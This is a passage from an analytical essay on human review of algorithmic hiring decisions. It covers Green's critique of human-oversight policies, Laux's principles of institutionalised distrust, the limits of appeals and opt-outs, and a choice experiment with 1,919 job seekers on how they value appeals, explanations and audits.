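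Rejected applicants often get no answer. According to *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022), employers rarely give feedback, and the feedback they do give is usually generic. This frustrates applicants and discourages them from applying to the same employer again. Rejection letters from almost 40 years earlier were just as vague, so software did not create the problem and returning to human screening would not solve it.

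In *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice*, Bhargava and Assadi (2023) defend job interviews while accepting that interviews predict performance poorly. They cite research in which decisions based on interviews explained at most 10% of the variation in job performance. They argue that interviews are still valuable because they let people choose whom they work with, and that better algorithms would not remove that value. This is a reason to keep people involved in the final choice, but it does not show that an employer owes an interview to each of 10,000 applicants.

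### Green's objection: review can protect a bad system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a specific output, which is individual review.

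Green starts from evidence that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. The hiring experiments mostly support this, although Jobindex recruiters did make the software's suggestions more balanced. Green then argues that unreliable review can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. If policymakers would not trust a system without someone to override it often, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

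Review also moves the blame to the people with the least power over the system. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

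Green proposes that institutions justify a system before using it. A public agency would have to show in a written report that software suits the decision, that the particular system is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it. The agency would test whether people can oversee the system in experiments, usually with laypeople first and then with the staff who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

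If a decision requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would leave most of the work to the algorithm. If it requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless tests show that it helps them. Checking whether an applicant has a licence is close to the first case, while judging an unusual career requires more discretion.

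A private employer could easily adopt the testing. For example, it could refuse to buy an interview-scoring system until its managers had caught most of the faults planted in trial files. Public approval would be harder to adopt because a private employer has no electorate to ask.

Green's argument is strongest against using review as proof that a system is safe. It is weaker against an applicant's claim to a hearing, and he accepts that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. An employer could owe the applicant a hearing and still need separate evidence that the system works. Even a careful hearing would not fix a system that scores something irrelevant to the job.

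### Laux's proposal: expect overseers to fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers are unreliable, but focuses on designing their role to account for this. He points out that democracies earn trust partly by distrusting the people in power, for instance through elections, courts and juries. Overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, so he proposes six principles to guard against both. The hiring examples in the table are not from his paper.

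| Principle | How it could apply to hiring |
|---|---|
| Justification | The employer tests reviewers on files with known faults |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors rotate, so that they depend less on one client |
| Collective decisions | Three people judge a difficult appeal |
| Limited competence of institutions | A separate body can check the auditors' work |
| Justiciability and accountability | An applicant can challenge a careless review |
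| Transparency | The employer publishes how many appeals succeed |

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent but gives them less time to learn how a system works. Group decisions may not improve accuracy. If three reviewers are each right on about 70% of appeals and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, but that falls to 35% if each reviewer is right only 40% of the time. If all three see the original score of 48 first, their mistakes probably won't be independent.

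Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but warns that it can create an illusion of certainty about values. Reviewers can show that they catch garbled transcripts, but showing that they decide fairly is much harder when people disagree about what is fair.

He designed the principles mainly for public institutions and has not tested them together, but private appeals bodies do exist. In 2022, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, restored a Facebook post that a partly automated system had removed. Few employers could afford anything similar, but most could have someone other than the original hiring manager hear an appeal.

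### Empty reviews, biased reviewers and people who never appeal

If having a say makes people feel better even when it changes nothing, employers could offer reviews just to earn goodwill. Zhao and Wei cite two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. An employer might get this benefit even if the manager barely looked at the file.

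A review is more than a courtesy only if the reviewer examines the evidence and can change the result. Reviewers who do this may still overturn few rejections, since 176 of the 180 rejections in the Colorado example were right. Records of what reviewers opened and the reasons they gave would be better evidence of whether they examined each case than the share of reviews that succeed.

Rejection by a person isn't always kinder, either. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026) announces a study in which people brooded and blamed themselves more after a rejection by a person than after one by an algorithm, though their immediate emotions did not differ significantly.

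Reviewers also bring their own preferences, as the hiring experiments showed, and an appeal gives reviewers more to react to. A confident applicant may argue her case better than an equally suitable one who writes poorly. The ICO tells employers that include meaningful human involvement to apply it consistently to all candidates at the same stage. Appeals can't fully meet that standard, because only applicants who ask get a second review.

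Green makes the related objection that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many don't know about the right or lack the means to use it. The ICO found that employers need to do more to tell candidates about automated decisions. Better notices would help some candidates, but not those who never came up in a database search.

The burden is heavier when many employers use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues reran the pymetrics models as if every applicant had applied for every position, and found that applicants would need to apply widely to be sure of reaching a human. If similar models repeatedly reject someone, an appeal may be their only way to reach one.

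### What 1,919 job seekers chose

In a September 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether job seekers value such procedures only for correcting errors. Their experiment included 1,919 US job seekers from Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by.

The systems differed in six features. AI decided alone, screened applicants before a person chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a person who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The other four features were each either present or absent: an explanation, the option of human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), human re-review after a rejection (an appeal) and an independent bias audit. The researchers varied each feature independently, so they could separate the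 value of an appeal from that of a low error rate.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature raised the chance that participants chose a system, and how much this effect changed as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%.

| Feature | Effect on choice | Change as errors rose (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement, compared with AI alone | +27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) |
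| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to 2.2) |
| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to 2.6) |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to 3.0) |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to 3.2) |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% also raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 percentage points, about as much as involving a person did.

If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them much more when mistakes were common. Suppose an appeal reverses half of all wrongful rejections. It then cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, or from 30% to 15%. Each point off the error rate was worth about 1.4 points in the choices, so the appeal should be worth about 7 points in the more accurate system and 21 in the less accurate one. Participants valued it at about 15 points in both. (This is a rough check, because the effects are not exact exchange rates.)

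Wang and colleagues decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points in either direction would be negligible, and their formal test required the whole confidence interval to lie within that range. The intervals for the appeal, opt-out and audit all did, as did the interval for explanation, which they analysed separately.

Human involvement did not pass the test. If people valued it for correcting errors, its effect should have grown with the error rate, but it was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The decline was not significant in a different statistical model, so it is weak evidence that people care less about human involvement when systems make more mistakes.

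Participants also preferred, by 3 points, a person who decides after seeing AI suggestions over one who sees only the applicants AI has passed. Only the first arrangement lets a person see the applications AI would reject, yet the preference for it did not grow with the error rate. The bias audit ranked last, although it is the only one of these features designed to find a small disadvantage for a whole group.

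### What the choices cannot settle

The results count against a simple error-correction explanation, but they do not prove that people wanted respect. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants may have doubted that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes. Participants may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated.

Alternatively, participants may have simply counted the attractive features without thinking about how they interact. The average payment of £0.84, at about £10.22 an hour, implies they spent roughly five minutes on the whole survey. Someone who quickly compares six rows may give "appeal available" the same credit whatever the error rate, even if they want appeals only to correct mistakes.

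The descriptions also didn't say how good each feature was or how much time and effort it took. "Available" could mean that a manager watches the whole recording or confirms the score in two seconds. Real appeals take time and often fail. Participants had to choose one of the two systems, had no job at stake, and were not representative of all job seekers. They were also more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 out of 5, on average) than to accept that employers have the right to decide this way (2.85). Application numbers are therefore a poor guide to whether people consider a process legitimate.

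Even perfect data on preferences would not establish what employers owe applicants. If preferences settled the matter, the low value participants put on audits would be a reason to drop audits, even though applicants can't see most of the disparities that audits reveal. The better argument for review is that an employer may have based an important decision on wrong or incomplete information, and the applicant may be the only person who can tell. That supports a duty to let applicants correct the facts and to have someone with authority consider and answer their reasons, but it does not require a person to read every application.

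An opt-out is harder to defend on these grounds, because choosing it can reveal something about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research by Jabarian and Reshidi, who used data from the experiment on AI-led interviews, where some applicants could choose their interviewer. In their model, applicants as a whole gain from the choice if employers ignore it, but weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment if employers treat it as evidence of ability. An employer that offers an opt-out should therefore hide who used it from the people who make the hiring decision, which may be impossible when one of them conducts the interview.
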